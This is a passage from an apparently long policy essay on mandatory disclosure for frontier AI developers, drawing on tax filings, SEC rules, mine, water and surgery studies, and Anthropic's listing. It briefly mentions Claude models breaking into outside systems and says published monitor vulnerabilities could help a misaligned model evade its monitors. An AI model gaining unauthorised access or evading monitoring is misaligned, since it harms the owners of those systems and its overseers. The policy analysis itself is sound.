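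A bigger problem is that the deletion probably meant less than the headlines suggested. OpenAI had used the short wording in its public charter since 2018. OpenAI (2024) used it again in a blog post that December, and Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), from a campaign against the company's restructuring, quoted it from OpenAI's articles of incorporation. So the 2024 return mostly brought the tax form into line with OpenAI's wording elsewhere. Later in that return, OpenAI still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" and lists at least $3 million in grants to nine universities for superalignment research.

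Ebrahim considers the deletion an explicit signal that OpenAI puts profit ahead of product safety. That may be true, but the deletion is weak evidence for it.

OpenAI's old returns are better evidence of its original mission than its later statements are, because it can't change what it told the IRS at the time. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that its founders had adopted the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The mission in the 2016 return is similar in spirit, but has more about openness and nothing about general intelligence.

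The wording of the mission has mattered more since the October 2025 restructuring. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the most important of the 20 concessions that state attorneys general obtained is that the company's directors must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. Ebrahim worries that boards will be hard to hold to account for safety if the mission doesn't mention it. The concern is fair, but a binding duty to ignore profit in safety decisions probably does more for safety than the wording of the mission on a tax form.

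### The promise to share documents

Readers could have settled what OpenAI's official mission was by checking its governing documents. Form 990 requires a charity to state whether it makes its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements public. In its 2020 and 2022 returns, OpenAI answered, "Documents available upon request."

In December 2023 the magazine Wired made such a request. OpenAI replied that its policy had changed and supplied only a financial statement that left out most of its operations. In the next return, OpenAI wrote that no documents were available to the public "except as required by law", and repeated this a year later.

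OpenAI was free to withdraw the offer, because federal tax law requires a charity to release its returns and its application for tax exemption, but not its bylaws or conflict-of-interest policy. Wired's request shows that a filing can be useful even when it contains little information, because this one contained a written promise that a journalist could test with one email.

Readers who look for striking words can miss a changed checkbox. OpenAI reported a consolidated audit in its 2023 return but answered no to the same question in its 2024 return. None of Ebrahim, Willison and Gioino mentions this. The explanation may be mundane, such as an unfinished audit or a mistake by the tax preparer, but the change matters more than the missing adverb to anyone who wants to check OpenAI's finances.

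### How many people open a company's annual report

The SEC publishes company filings in an online database called EDGAR and has released logs of who downloads what. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) uses the logs for 2003 to 2012, excluding automated requests. The average listed company's annual report, or 10-K, got 28.4 requests over the day of filing and the day after. The median company's got nine on the day of filing, according to a passage quoted in Advisor Perspectives (2018).

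These numbers understate readership because many investors read filings on a company's own website or through a paid data service. The average is also a poor estimate for a company like Alphabet, which thousands of people follow. Still, it seems unlikely that many investors closely read the typical 10-K.

Disclosure may not need many readers to be effective. Drake, Roulstone and Thornock (2015), in *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR*, found that the average user visits EDGAR only a few times a quarter, while a small group visits almost daily and opens many filings. Traffic rises when a company corrects its accounts or its shares do badly. A fraud investigation needs roughly this mix of a few professionals who read regularly and others who read when something has gone wrong. Loughran and McDonald also found surprisingly little difference in readership between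 companies with and without listed shares, so people would read OpenAI's 10-K if Congress made the company file one without listing.

Professionals still miss information in the filings. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, measured how much each company changed the wording of its reports from the previous ones. Buying shares in companies that had changed little and betting against those that had changed a lot would have earned up to 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year, beyond what the usual risk measures would predict. Changed wording also predicted lower profits and bankruptcies.

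Share prices didn't react when the reports came out, but moved months later, when the bad news became obvious. Cohen and colleagues conclude that investors weren't paying attention to the reports.

The 22% is the top of the range. NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* (2018) gives 0.34% to 0.58% a month when large companies count for more, or about 4% to 7% a year. Investors therefore seem to read big companies' reports more carefully, which is reassuring for Alphabet or Anthropic, but even 4% a year is a large return to miss in a public document.

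ThinkAdvisor (2018) summarises evidence that the market responds immediately to the tables in a company's report but only slowly to the text. A typical company's text grew from about 15,000 words in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2017. A regulator who wants investors to notice a safety figure should therefore require companies to report it in a table.

### Whether donors act on charity ratings

Most donors will never read a Form 990, but they might look at a star rating based on one. Researchers disagree about whether these ratings change how much people give.

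Szper and Prakash (2011), in *Charity Watchdogs and the Limits of Information-Based Regulation*, followed 90 nonprofits in Washington State and found that changes in their Charity Navigator ratings tended not to affect donations. Charity managers told them that donors rely on familiarity, word of mouth and a charity's visibility in the community.

Gordon, Knock and Neely (2009) found the opposite in *The Role of Rating Agencies in the Market for Charitable Contributions*. In their larger national sample, charities whose ratings rose received more money, and those whose ratings fell received less.

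Sample size explains part of the disagreement. Suppose that donations to a charity typically swing by 30% a year for unrelated reasons, and that half of 90 charities gain a star. The difference in average change between the two halves has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so any effect much smaller than 12 points would usually go undetected. Szper and Prakash's result is good evidence against a huge effect but not against a modest one.

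The positive result may not be causal, because a well-run charity may win both a better rating and more donations. Yörük (2016) dealt with this in *Charity Ratings* by comparing charities that scored just above the cut-off for an extra star with those just below it, which are nearly identical except for the star. The extra star raised donations to small, little-known charities by about a fifth, but had no reliable effect on donations to large, well-known ones.

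Yörük's result explains the other two. People use a charity's rating when they know little else about the charity, and ignore it when they already have an opinion. Frontier developers are well known, like the Red Cross, so a safety rating would probably influence their ordinary customers less than it would influence customers choosing among unfamiliar start-ups.

Donors can exert pressure only if they also give money that they could withhold. OpenAI's nonprofit reported $4,433 in contributions for 2024, so a donor boycott would have cost it very little.

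### Turning filings into usable data

Someone usually has to process a filing before many people can use it. ProPublica puts Form 990s in a searchable database, charity raters convert them into star ratings, and financial data companies load 10-Ks into spreadsheets. Epoch AI did this for compute when it calculated a growth rate from Anthropic's filed expenses.

The IRS used to release charity returns as scanned images, even when the charity had filed electronically, so anyone who wanted to analyze the figures by computer had to have them retyped. After the campaign group Public.Resource.Org sued and won, the IRS began publishing electronic returns as structured data in 2016. A 2019 law then required nearly all charities to file electronically. A program can now pull the same line from hundreds of thousands of returns, a task that once took a funded research project.

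The SEC made a similar change in 2009, when it began requiring companies to tag each figure in their accounts in a standard computer-readable format, partly in the hope of helping small investors. Blankespoor, Miller and White (2014), in *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the XBRL Mandate*, found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened around the first tagged reports. This gap tends to widen when traders fear that others know more than they do, so professionals with the right software may have benefited first.

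Tags work only for items with an agreed definition. A program can compare the revenue of Anthropic and Alphabet in seconds, but not their compute or safety spending, because accounting rules define neither. A tag that one company invents for itself doesn't make the figures comparable.

Intermediaries can add errors. Grantable, a site for people seeking grants, correctly shows that OpenAI's nonprofit made $7.6 million of grants in 2024, but it labels the source as Form 990-PF. That is the return for private foundations, and OpenAI's nonprofit didn't file one. A reader who relied on the label would be wrong about which rules apply to the nonprofit. Such errors are much less harmful than errors in the return itself, though, because the original return is one click away.

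### Whether language models make close reading cheap

The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus run to 69,800 words, which would take a person more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. A language model would process them as about 93,000 tokens (word fragments), costing 47 cents at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. At the same price, comparing two successive 60,000-word annual reports would cost about 80 cents, and doing this for 4,000 companies would cost about $3,200.

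Reading filings therefore takes little effort now, but comparing them was already easy before language models existed. Cohen and colleagues used simple measures of text similarity that any hedge fund could have run in the 1990s. Investors didn't compare filings because they didn't expect to find anything, and an easier tool only partly fixes that. Language models add judgement about which changes matter. Ordinary software can flag a deleted word but can't show that the company had used the shorter version elsewhere for years.

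In a student project at UC San Diego, Sun tested a version of the *Lazy Prices* trading strategy from January 2020 to June 2026 and found that it still beat an index fund after adjusting for risk. The strategy's profits should have disappeared if investors now read everything with AI, so the result gives no sign that they have become attentive readers. The evidence is weak, though, because a strategy can beat the index for many reasons and most of the period came before today's models.

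Anthropic's S-1 is a more recent test of outside scrutiny, and outsiders were at least quick to analyze it. Two days after it became public, Mowshowitz published a section-by-section reading with 35 headings and linked to charts that someone else had already made from the data with Claude. OpenAI's far shorter tax return had been available for 88 days before Willison examined it, but investors weren't going to rely on it to commit billions of dollars, as they would with the S-1.

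The quality was decent but uneven. Mowshowitz pointed out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that is supposed to guard Anthropic's mission, a governance point that the financial coverage could easily have buried. When some commentators accused the company of hiding its third-quarter results, Mowshowitz replied that 26 days was too short to prepare them to the standard of a prospectus, and correctly predicted that they would appear in the next amendment, which came five days later. But Mowshowitz's estimate of compute commitments, roughly $800 billion, was about a tenth below the total that Anthropic then supplied, and other professionals' estimates were much further off.

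Better readers couldn't have corrected those totals, because Anthropic had left the overall figure blank. An AI model given the same pages would also have had to guess, and might have guessed more confidently. Mowshowitz also complains that prospectuses are mostly repetitive boilerplate, which companies can now generate with AI as easily as readers can digest it. Claude may be biased when judging its own maker's filing, but a sceptical reader can give the same document to a rival's model and compare the answers.

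### Who would use a safety schedule

Suppose a law required each frontier developer to publish a safety schedule, a short table of the compute and money it devoted to each kind of safety work and the number of serious incidents. Several groups would have a reason to read it, each interested in different rows.

Investors would probably be the first to read the filings, and would care most about incidents, because those lead to lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. The spending rows are less useful to them, and some might prefer low spending.

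Business customers have more direct power, since they can switch to another model or write safety terms into a contract. A bank choosing a model wants to know how often the model leaks data or takes unauthorised actions. But the bank has little reason to pay extra for research that protects everyone from a rogue system, because most of the benefit would go to other people. Large customers can already demand answers before they sign, so a public schedule would mainly help small customers, who have to accept the standard terms.

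Insurers may have good reason to read the filings, because they make money by judging risk and can charge careless companies more. The trade magazine Claims Journal (2026) reprinted Ebrahim's article, which suggests at least some curiosity about OpenAI's safety commitments. But an insurer needs to know how often incidents happen and what they cost, and the share of compute spent on alignment doesn't show either. An insurer can also require a developer to answer confidential questions before it sells a policy, and can often refuse to pay if the answers were false. It could compare those answers with a schedule. Even good data might not help with the worst risks, since no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, and some insurers have responded to uncertainty about AI by trying to exclude it from their policies.

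Current and former employees are the readers most likely to notice a wrong figure. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, who had worked on safety there, pointed out that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). Fortune (2025) reports that other experts praised the revision for its clearer risk categories. Adler already knew what the old version had required and why it mattered, while an outsider comparing the two texts would have had to work that out. A current employee could go further and compare the published safety share with the chips their own team received. Job candidates could also use the schedule to choose between employers, and developers compete hard for researchers.

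Legislators can do the most with a disclosure schedule, but they have little time to read one. In 2024, five senators wrote to OpenAI to ask what percentage of its compute went to safety. A mandatory schedule would have given them that figure every year. They could also have compared it with Anthropic's and used both to decide whether to set a minimum. In practice, their staff would rely on someone else to point out which figures had changed.

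The reader would often be a campaign group. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project compiled *The OpenAI Files*, a report on OpenAI's restructuring and conduct, and The Tech Oversight Project (2025) used it to urge lawmakers to treat the company as warily as they treat other big technology firms. In September 2026, after OpenAI announced a voluntary framework for reporting incidents in which its models misbehave, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far wouldn't cover such incidents, and called for broader laws. Groups like these would read every row, and cheap AI tools help them more than they help hedge funds, which could always afford analysts. But they buy little from the developers and own few of their shares, so a discovery has no effect until they persuade a journalist, a prosecutor or a large customer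 to care about it.

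## Whether disclosure changes what companies do

A campaign group that finds something in a filing still needs the company to act differently. Economists call a change in conduct caused by a disclosure rule a "real effect", to distinguish it from a change in what the company reports. They usually measure it by comparing organisations that must disclose with similar ones that needn't, before and after the rule begins. Suppose safety violations fall from 100 to 80 a year at companies the rule covers, and from 100 to 90 at the others. Violations at the covered companies would probably have fallen to 90 without the rule, so the rule cut them by 10 out of 90, or 11%. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule.

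### Putting known facts where investors look

Some of the best evidence concerns safety records that the federal mine safety agency was already publishing on its website. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed mine owners to include injuries and safety citations in their 10-Ks and 10-Qs as well. They must also file an 8-K when an inspector issues an "imminent danger order", which requires people to leave a dangerous part of a mine.

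Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett compared mines whose owners had to file with mines whose owners didn't. The rule reduced citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, and productivity fell by 0.9%. The drop in productivity makes the safety gains more believable, because simply recording fewer injuries wouldn't slow miners down, but stopping a dangerous machine would.

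Investors reacted more strongly when a citation appeared in an 8-K as well as on the website. The median fall in the share price was 1.4 percentage points larger than when the citation appeared only on the website. After an imminent danger order, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much if the company had filed an 8-K. The researchers describe SEC filings as highly visible to the financial community.

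The main weakness is timing, because Congress passed the law less than four months after the explosion at Massey Energy's mine. If the publicity put more pressure on large listed companies than on private ones, the comparison would overstate the rule's effect. Investors may also have become more sensitive to mine safety by the time companies began filing the 8-Ks.

A British rule on greenhouse gases had a similar effect. Since 2013, listed companies incorporated in the UK have had to state their total emissions in their annual reports. A public register already gave the emissions of each large industrial site in Europe's carbon trading scheme, but readers had to work out which company owned each site. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 companies covered by the rule with 104 listed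 companies elsewhere in Europe. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% more, with no significant change in their gross margins.

These companies couldn't have produced the 8% by redefining emissions, because the figures came from the register, whose rules for measuring and verifying emissions stayed the same. But all 24 companies were incorporated in Britain, so anything else that affected British companies after 2013 could look like an effect of the rule. Downar and colleagues left out power stations for this reason, since Britain had raised the carbon price for them that year. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because an earlier version of the study put it at 14% to 18%.

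The 8% is the average cut across companies, not the cut in total emissions. The British companies in the study emitted an average of 808,000 tonnes a year each, but the median was 47,000, so a few companies produced most of the emissions. Those few could have cut very little without changing the average much. A company could also lower its direct emissions by buying electricity instead of burning its own fuel.

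Both studies suggest that a developer might behave differently if it had to repeat in its 10-K what it already says elsewhere. Anthropic disclosed its three security incidents in web posts, where it also reported using 6% of its research compute for safety. Many fund managers probably never saw those posts. But the studies covered mine citations written by government inspectors and emissions checked by accredited verifiers, while nobody outside Anthropic has checked the 6% figure.

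### When customers can't leave

Since the late 1990s, American water utilities have had to report to their customers every year on the quality of their water, including any violations of federal standards. Utilities with at least 10,000 customers must mail the report, medium-sized ones must publish it (in a local newspaper, for example), and the smallest can provide it on request.

Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 utilities in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. The larger utilities, which had to mail their reports, reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

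Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) later studied more than 46,000 utilities across the country in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* They found that disclosure reduced health violations by about 33% and that the improvement lasted for at least the four years they could observe. The requirement to disclose mattered much more than the method of disclosure. Mailing the report may have helped a little more than printing it in a newspaper, but that difference disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

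Customers probably could not have forced this improvement. Nearly every utility is a monopoly in its area, half of those in the study were publicly owned, and people who switch to bottled water still need tap water for washing. Political pressure may have contributed, but utilities responded about equally regardless of their customers' incomes or party loyalties. Baker and colleagues think utilities most likely improved because they learned about their own problems by measuring them and writing them up, though the researchers had no data on utilities' internal processes to test this.

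Part of the 33% fall in recorded violations may reflect missing records rather than fewer violations. A government audit published in 2011 estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the federal database. Underreporting probably can't explain the whole fall, because even if states had reported every violation before the rule and 76% afterwards, the recorded number would have fallen by only 24%. It is harder to rule out that utilities avoided finding violations by choosing when and where to take samples. Earlier research had found some doing this, and checking for it nationally would have required paper records from every utility.

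AI developers might also learn from having to report. To publish the share of its compute used for safety over a whole year instead of one week, Anthropic would have to label jobs all year, and its executives would see the results. But learning helps most when managers want to fix a problem they hadn't noticed. Few utility managers want bacteria in the water, whereas a developer that uses 2% of its compute for safety has probably chosen that level.

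### When a better number means worse care

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate from heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons know things about their patients that the data don't include. A surgeon could improve their published rate by turning away patients who seemed sicker than the data showed.

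In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons admitted that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether this had harmed patients. The study used records of nearly 1.8 million elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994. It included patients whether or not they later had surgery, so surgeons' choices about whom to operate on didn't affect who was in the sample.

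After the report cards appeared, the severity of bypass patients' illness in the two states fell by 4% to 5% relative to other states, measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Heart attack patients as a whole showed no such change. Surgeons operated more often on the healthier patients, who benefited slightly. The sicker patients had more repeat heart attacks, and the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a usual rate of 9.4%. Hospital spending also rose.

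Dranove and colleagues also found a benefit. Sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. But the researchers concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the first few years. The study ends in 1994, so it can't show whether surgeons later improved enough to make up for the harm.

Other researchers had found large improvements in New York by looking only at patients who had surgery, which can mislead. Suppose 1,000 people need a bypass. Of the 800 healthier ones, 2% die if they have the operation. Of the 200 sickest, 10% die with the operation and 20% without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, 36 people die and the published death rate is 3.6%. If they turn away the sickest, the published rate falls to 2%, but 56 people die.

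AI developers could similarly improve a published incident count by looking less hard for incidents. Suppose two developers each have 100 serious incidents a year. One monitors its AI agents closely and catches 80, and the other catches 20. The careful developer would look four times as dangerous, and a customer who trusted the figures would choose the careless one. Developers could also run easier safety tests or stop testing for the abilities that worry them most. Requiring them to publish how much they monitored alongside what they found could reduce the problem, but someone would still have to judge how good the monitoring was.

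### The cybersecurity rule

The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule is the closest American precedent for a duty to report AI incidents, and the model for the proposal by Strauss and colleagues. A company must file an 8-K within four business days of deciding that a cyberattack is material. The rule took effect for most companies in December 2023 and for smaller ones in June 2024. Companies must also describe in their 10-Ks how they manage cybersecurity risk.

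The four days start when the company makes its decision, not when the attack happens or is discovered. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but outsiders cannot easily tell when it had enough information to decide.

In the first months, companies used the new 8-K item inconsistently. Microsoft used it in January 2024 to report that Russian hackers had read senior executives' emails, although it hadn't concluded that the attack was material. Several others did the same, perhaps to be safe. That May, a senior SEC official asked companies to report such attacks under the optional item for other events, because investors might otherwise assume that every attack reported under the new item was material.

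The first filings often came too early to show the damage, though companies must update them when they learn more. When UnitedHealth reported an attack on its payments subsidiary, Change Healthcare, in February 2024, it hadn't yet decided whether the attack was likely to have a material effect on its finances. The attack disrupted pharmacies and hospitals across the country and cost the company about $3 billion that year.

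An event can harm many people without materially affecting a company's finances. In July 2024, AT&T disclosed that hackers had stolen call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers, but told investors that it didn't expect a material effect on its finances. The company had learned of the theft in April, and the Justice Department had allowed it to delay the disclosure on security grounds.

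A disclosure duty can give attackers another way to threaten a company that refuses to pay. In November 2023, before the SEC's rule took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the agency that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, hadn't reported the gang's attack.

These cases show that the rule changed what companies report, but they don't show whether it made companies more secure. The rule covered almost every listed company within six months, so there is no good comparison group among them. A rise in reported attacks could mean that attacks increased, that companies got better at detecting them, or that companies reported more out of legal caution. Researchers could compare listed companies with private ones, but private companies rarely disclose the attacks they suffer.

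An AI incident rule that copied this one would probably miss some of the most informative events. The three break-ins by Claude models in July 2026 caused little reported financial damage, so a company might reasonably have judged them immaterial. A fixed list of reportable events, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to an outside computer system, would leave less to the company's judgement.

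### Which AI figures could change conduct

The mine, carbon and water rules all used government-defined units (citations, tonnes and violations). Readers could compare organisations, and managers could see what would improve the figure. Downar and colleagues summarise a longer list of conditions from Hombach and Sellhorn, who argue that for disclosure to change what companies do, the rule must be precise, be enforced and increase transparency, and the information must bear on the company's value. Managers must also have the freedom and motivation to improve.

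The water utilities example shows that disclosure can work even when its audience can't leave. The surgeons example shows that a figure people can compare, an interested audience and a reputation at stake aren't enough if there is an easier way to improve the figure than doing the job better. The table applies these conditions to three figures that a law could require AI developers to disclose.

| Figure | Can readers compare developers? | Who might respond | Easiest way to improve it |
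|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Yes, if the law defines them and developers monitor equally well | Business customers, investors, insurers | Monitor less |
| Safety share of compute | Not without an agreed definition of safety | Job candidates, legislators | Relabel other research |
| Days of safety testing before release | Yes, but not the quality of the tests | Business customers, legislators | Start the clock earlier |

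Incident counts are the most promising because customers and investors already have reasons to care about them. If a company worth $1 trillion suffered the 1.4-point fall in the mining study, its shareholders would lose $14 billion. One incident is unlikely to matter that much to such a large company, but even a hundredth of that fall would cost shareholders $140 million, or 140 times the maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53.

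The cost of improving also matters. Downar and colleagues calculate that a company emitting a million tonnes a year could cut its emissions by a tenth for €10 million, even at the extremely high price of €100 a tonne. At its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would have to redirect nearly $400 million of compute a year to raise safety's share of its compute by one percentage point. Disclosure alone is less likely to lead to such an expensive change, unless the developer would lose a lot of business or staff if it didn't make the change.

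Staff may put more pressure on companies in AI than in most industries. Downar and colleagues suggest that employees who care about the climate may accept less pay from a company that can prove its progress. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and many have strong views about safety. A developer with a poor published record might have to pay more to keep them, which would give its managers a financial reason to improve.

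### Whose interests the discipline serves

Companies write accounts for shareholders, so the pressure those accounts create may not serve anyone else. The best-known test of who benefits concerns the 1964 law that created section 12(g). The law extended the reporting duties of exchange-listed companies to large companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges, or "over the counter".

Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, compared the newly covered companies with similar listed ones. Between when the law was proposed and when it took effect, shares in the companies it affected most gained 11.5% to 22.1% more than those of the comparison group. They gained about another 3.5% around the time each company announced that it had begun to comply. Some of these gains may have come at the expense of insiders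 who could no longer exploit what they knew. But the economists also suggest that disclosure made managers focus more narrowly on maximising shareholder value.

Battalio, Hatch and Loughran (2011), in *Who benefited from the disclosure mandates of the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments?*, doubt that shareholders gained from the mandate. Most of the over-the-counter companies in the earlier studies already gave investors financial information before it took effect. The three researchers also looked at companies that moved to the New York Stock Exchange, where disclosure had long been compulsory. If stricter disclosure had been part of the reason share prices rose when companies moved, the rise should have shrunk once the law required over-the-counter companies to disclose too, but it didn't change significantly. The clearest beneficiary they found was the exchange, which attracted more companies.

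By contrast, *Mandatory Disclosure and Stock Returns*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes research that found share prices were much less volatile after the 1964 law, and that shares made unusual gains of up to 22% while investors were expecting it. That seems large for a rule that many companies already partly followed, but some gain is plausible because a legal duty could have made their voluntary figures more trustworthy.

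None of these studies examines whether customers, workers or the public gained. If disclosure does make managers concentrate on shareholder value, it will improve safety only where danger costs shareholders money. An accident can close a mine and lead to lawsuits, so a mine owner's shareholders had good reason to want safer mines. Research on how to control AI systems much more powerful than today's mostly benefits people who don't own the developer's shares, and a manager under closer scrutiny might cut it first.

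### Whether markets punish safety or reward it

Investors might punish a listed AI developer for putting safety or public benefit ahead of profit. Before Anthropic listed, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that analysts might judge the company slow and too cautious if OpenAI released a stronger model first, and that angry investors could make its quarterly earnings calls brutal. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because of the company's public benefit status.

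Filings may make this worse because they show the costs of caution more clearly than its benefits. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. If a delay cost it 1% of that, its next few 10-Qs would together report $680 million less revenue. If the delay also made a catastrophe less likely, the accounts would not show that benefit.

Anthropic's strategy adds to the pressure. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that AI that helps build better AI is the core of the business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Investors who bought shares on that basis have little reason to welcome a long pause in this work.

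The reply is that danger is also bad for business. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurance, auditing, purchasing standards and investors' own checks can reward safer developers, if standardised disclosures let people tell them apart. They point to owners of commercial buildings, who put on new roofs and made other improvements after insurers raised premiums in areas prone to natural disasters. They use a simple formula for how a cautious investor values an uncertain profit:

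risk-adjusted value = expected profit − (risk aversion × standard deviation of profit)

Suppose one developer expects a profit of $10 billion with a standard deviation of $8 billion, and a safer rival expects $9 billion with a standard deviation of $4 billion. An investor with a risk aversion of 0.5 subtracts half the standard deviation from the expected profit, which values the first at $6 billion and the second at $7 billion. This investor prefers the safer company even though it expects to earn less. An investor whose excitement about AI lowers their risk aversion to 0.1 would choose the riskier one.

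Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the formula covers only private returns and that markets alone can't protect the public. The gap between private and public losses is largest for the worst disasters, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is only $1 billion. A safety measure that removed the risk for $5 billion would leave the public far better off, while costing shareholders $4 billion more than it saved them.

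Insurance could narrow the gap if the law required it, because developers would pay in advance, through premiums, for harm to others. Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds, which pass an insurer's largest losses to investors, could cover some societal-scale incidents. They acknowledge that insurers would struggle to price the risk, partly because many businesses rely on the same few models and could fail together.

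Markets probably reward developers for preventing ordinary failures, such as leaked data and unreliable agents, but reward them much too little for preventing catastrophes. Diversified investors are a partial exception. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would lose on all of them in a global disaster, so it should want more caution than someone who owns only the developer. However, it would need shareholder votes to act on that preference.

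### Anthropic's first weeks as a listed company

Outside investors can't outvote Anthropic's founders. The cover pages of Anthropic's prospectus describe five classes of shares:

| Class | Held by | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of general votes | No |
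| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Generally elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

An investor who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general votes, which also elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. An activist fund therefore couldn't replace the board to make Anthropic cut its safety spending, as it might at an ordinary company. But the same structure protects the founders from shareholders who want more safety. The pension fund could propose a stricter policy and lose even if every other outside investor supported it.

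Unless the employees sided with the founders, the trust could resist them. Mowshowitz expects the trust to gain control once enough founders have left, and considers it a good governance body rather than a safety body. The public benefit status doesn't add much outside pressure either. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to make directors balance the company's interests with the public's, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

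The share price can still influence people whom shareholders can't remove. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, and it may need to sell more of them to pay for its compute commitments. A long fall in the price would make both harder.

The first test came on 30 November 2026, eleven days after the shares began trading, when Anthropic announced its pretraining delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market next opened. In the same announcement, Anthropic's chief executive said the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to work such as alignment and security. Investors opposed to spending on safety would be expected to dislike both the delay and the reassignments.

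The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution. Some investors may have bought the shares because of rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The announcement also called for laws that would slow the whole industry, which could protect a leading company from its rivals. The delay affected a model that hadn't begun its main training, as the title of ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) shows, so Anthropic wasn't withholding a finished product.

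The rise could also have been chance. If a newly listed stock typically moves by about 5% a day, it will rise by 7% or more roughly one day in twelve. To detect an average reaction of 1%, researchers would need around 100 safety announcements. Still, the rise counts against the most pessimistic prediction, that investors would immediately punish any delay.

No filing appears to have caused the delay either. Amodei described it as a precaution, not a response to an incident. The visible pressure came from people who already followed the company closely and didn't need a 10-K to form an opinion. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day it listed.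 A delay long enough to reduce revenue while a competitor released a better model would test investors' patience more.

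## What audits, inspections and confidential reports add

Some of the facts missing from AI developers' filings would help rivals or attackers if published, and most readers would have no way to check them. Instead of making developers publish these facts, lawmakers could have them show the facts to someone who can test them, and make the results public.

### The costs of publishing more

Companies often keep a figure secret because rivals could use it. The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia modelled this choice in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). In the model, a manager knows what the company is worth and can either publish the truth or stay silent. Publishing has a "proprietary cost" because it helps competitors. Investors know this, so they value a silent company at the average value of the companies that would choose silence.

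Suppose companies are worth anything from $0 to $100 million, every value is equally likely, and publishing costs $10 million. Companies worth more than $20 million publish, and the rest stay silent. Investors therefore value a silent company at $10 million, the average for that group. A company worth $60 million publishes because it is still valued at $50 million after the cost. A company worth $15 million stays silent because publishing would leave it with only $5 million. A company worth $20 million would end up with $10 million either way.

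If publishing were free, every company would publish, because investors would assume the worst about any that stayed silent. No company would publish if it cost $50 million. Investors therefore have reason to treat silence as a bad sign, but a weaker one when rivals could gain a lot from the disclosure. A developer with an embarrassing safety share can claim to be protecting its secrets, and the claim is more believable if publishing really is expensive. A mandate would expose that developer, but it would also impose the $10 million cost on every company that had stayed silent.

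For Anthropic, the proprietary cost of publishing a yearly safety share would probably be small, because rivals can already read in its prospectus what it spends on compute, how much it has agreed to buy, and roughly how much goes to serving customers. More detailed or recent figures could do real harm. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that how a developer divides its compute could reveal a new pretraining run well before release. If a developer moved a lot of compute to internal research, its competitors might feel they had to do the same. An annual figure avoids most of this risk, because a 10-K filed at the end of March describes work done three to fifteen months earlier.

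Attackers gain little from totals in dollars or chip-hours, but they could use a description of how a developer's safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues mention David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, who spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing those before Anthropic had fixed them would have helped intruders, and perhaps a misaligned model trying to avoid its monitors.

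Compliance is cheap for developers of this size. If a thorough safety audit took 20 person-years at $500,000 each, it would cost $10 million, which Anthropic took in about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Two bigger constraints are the shortage of people who can do the work and the burden on start-ups only just large enough for the rules to apply.

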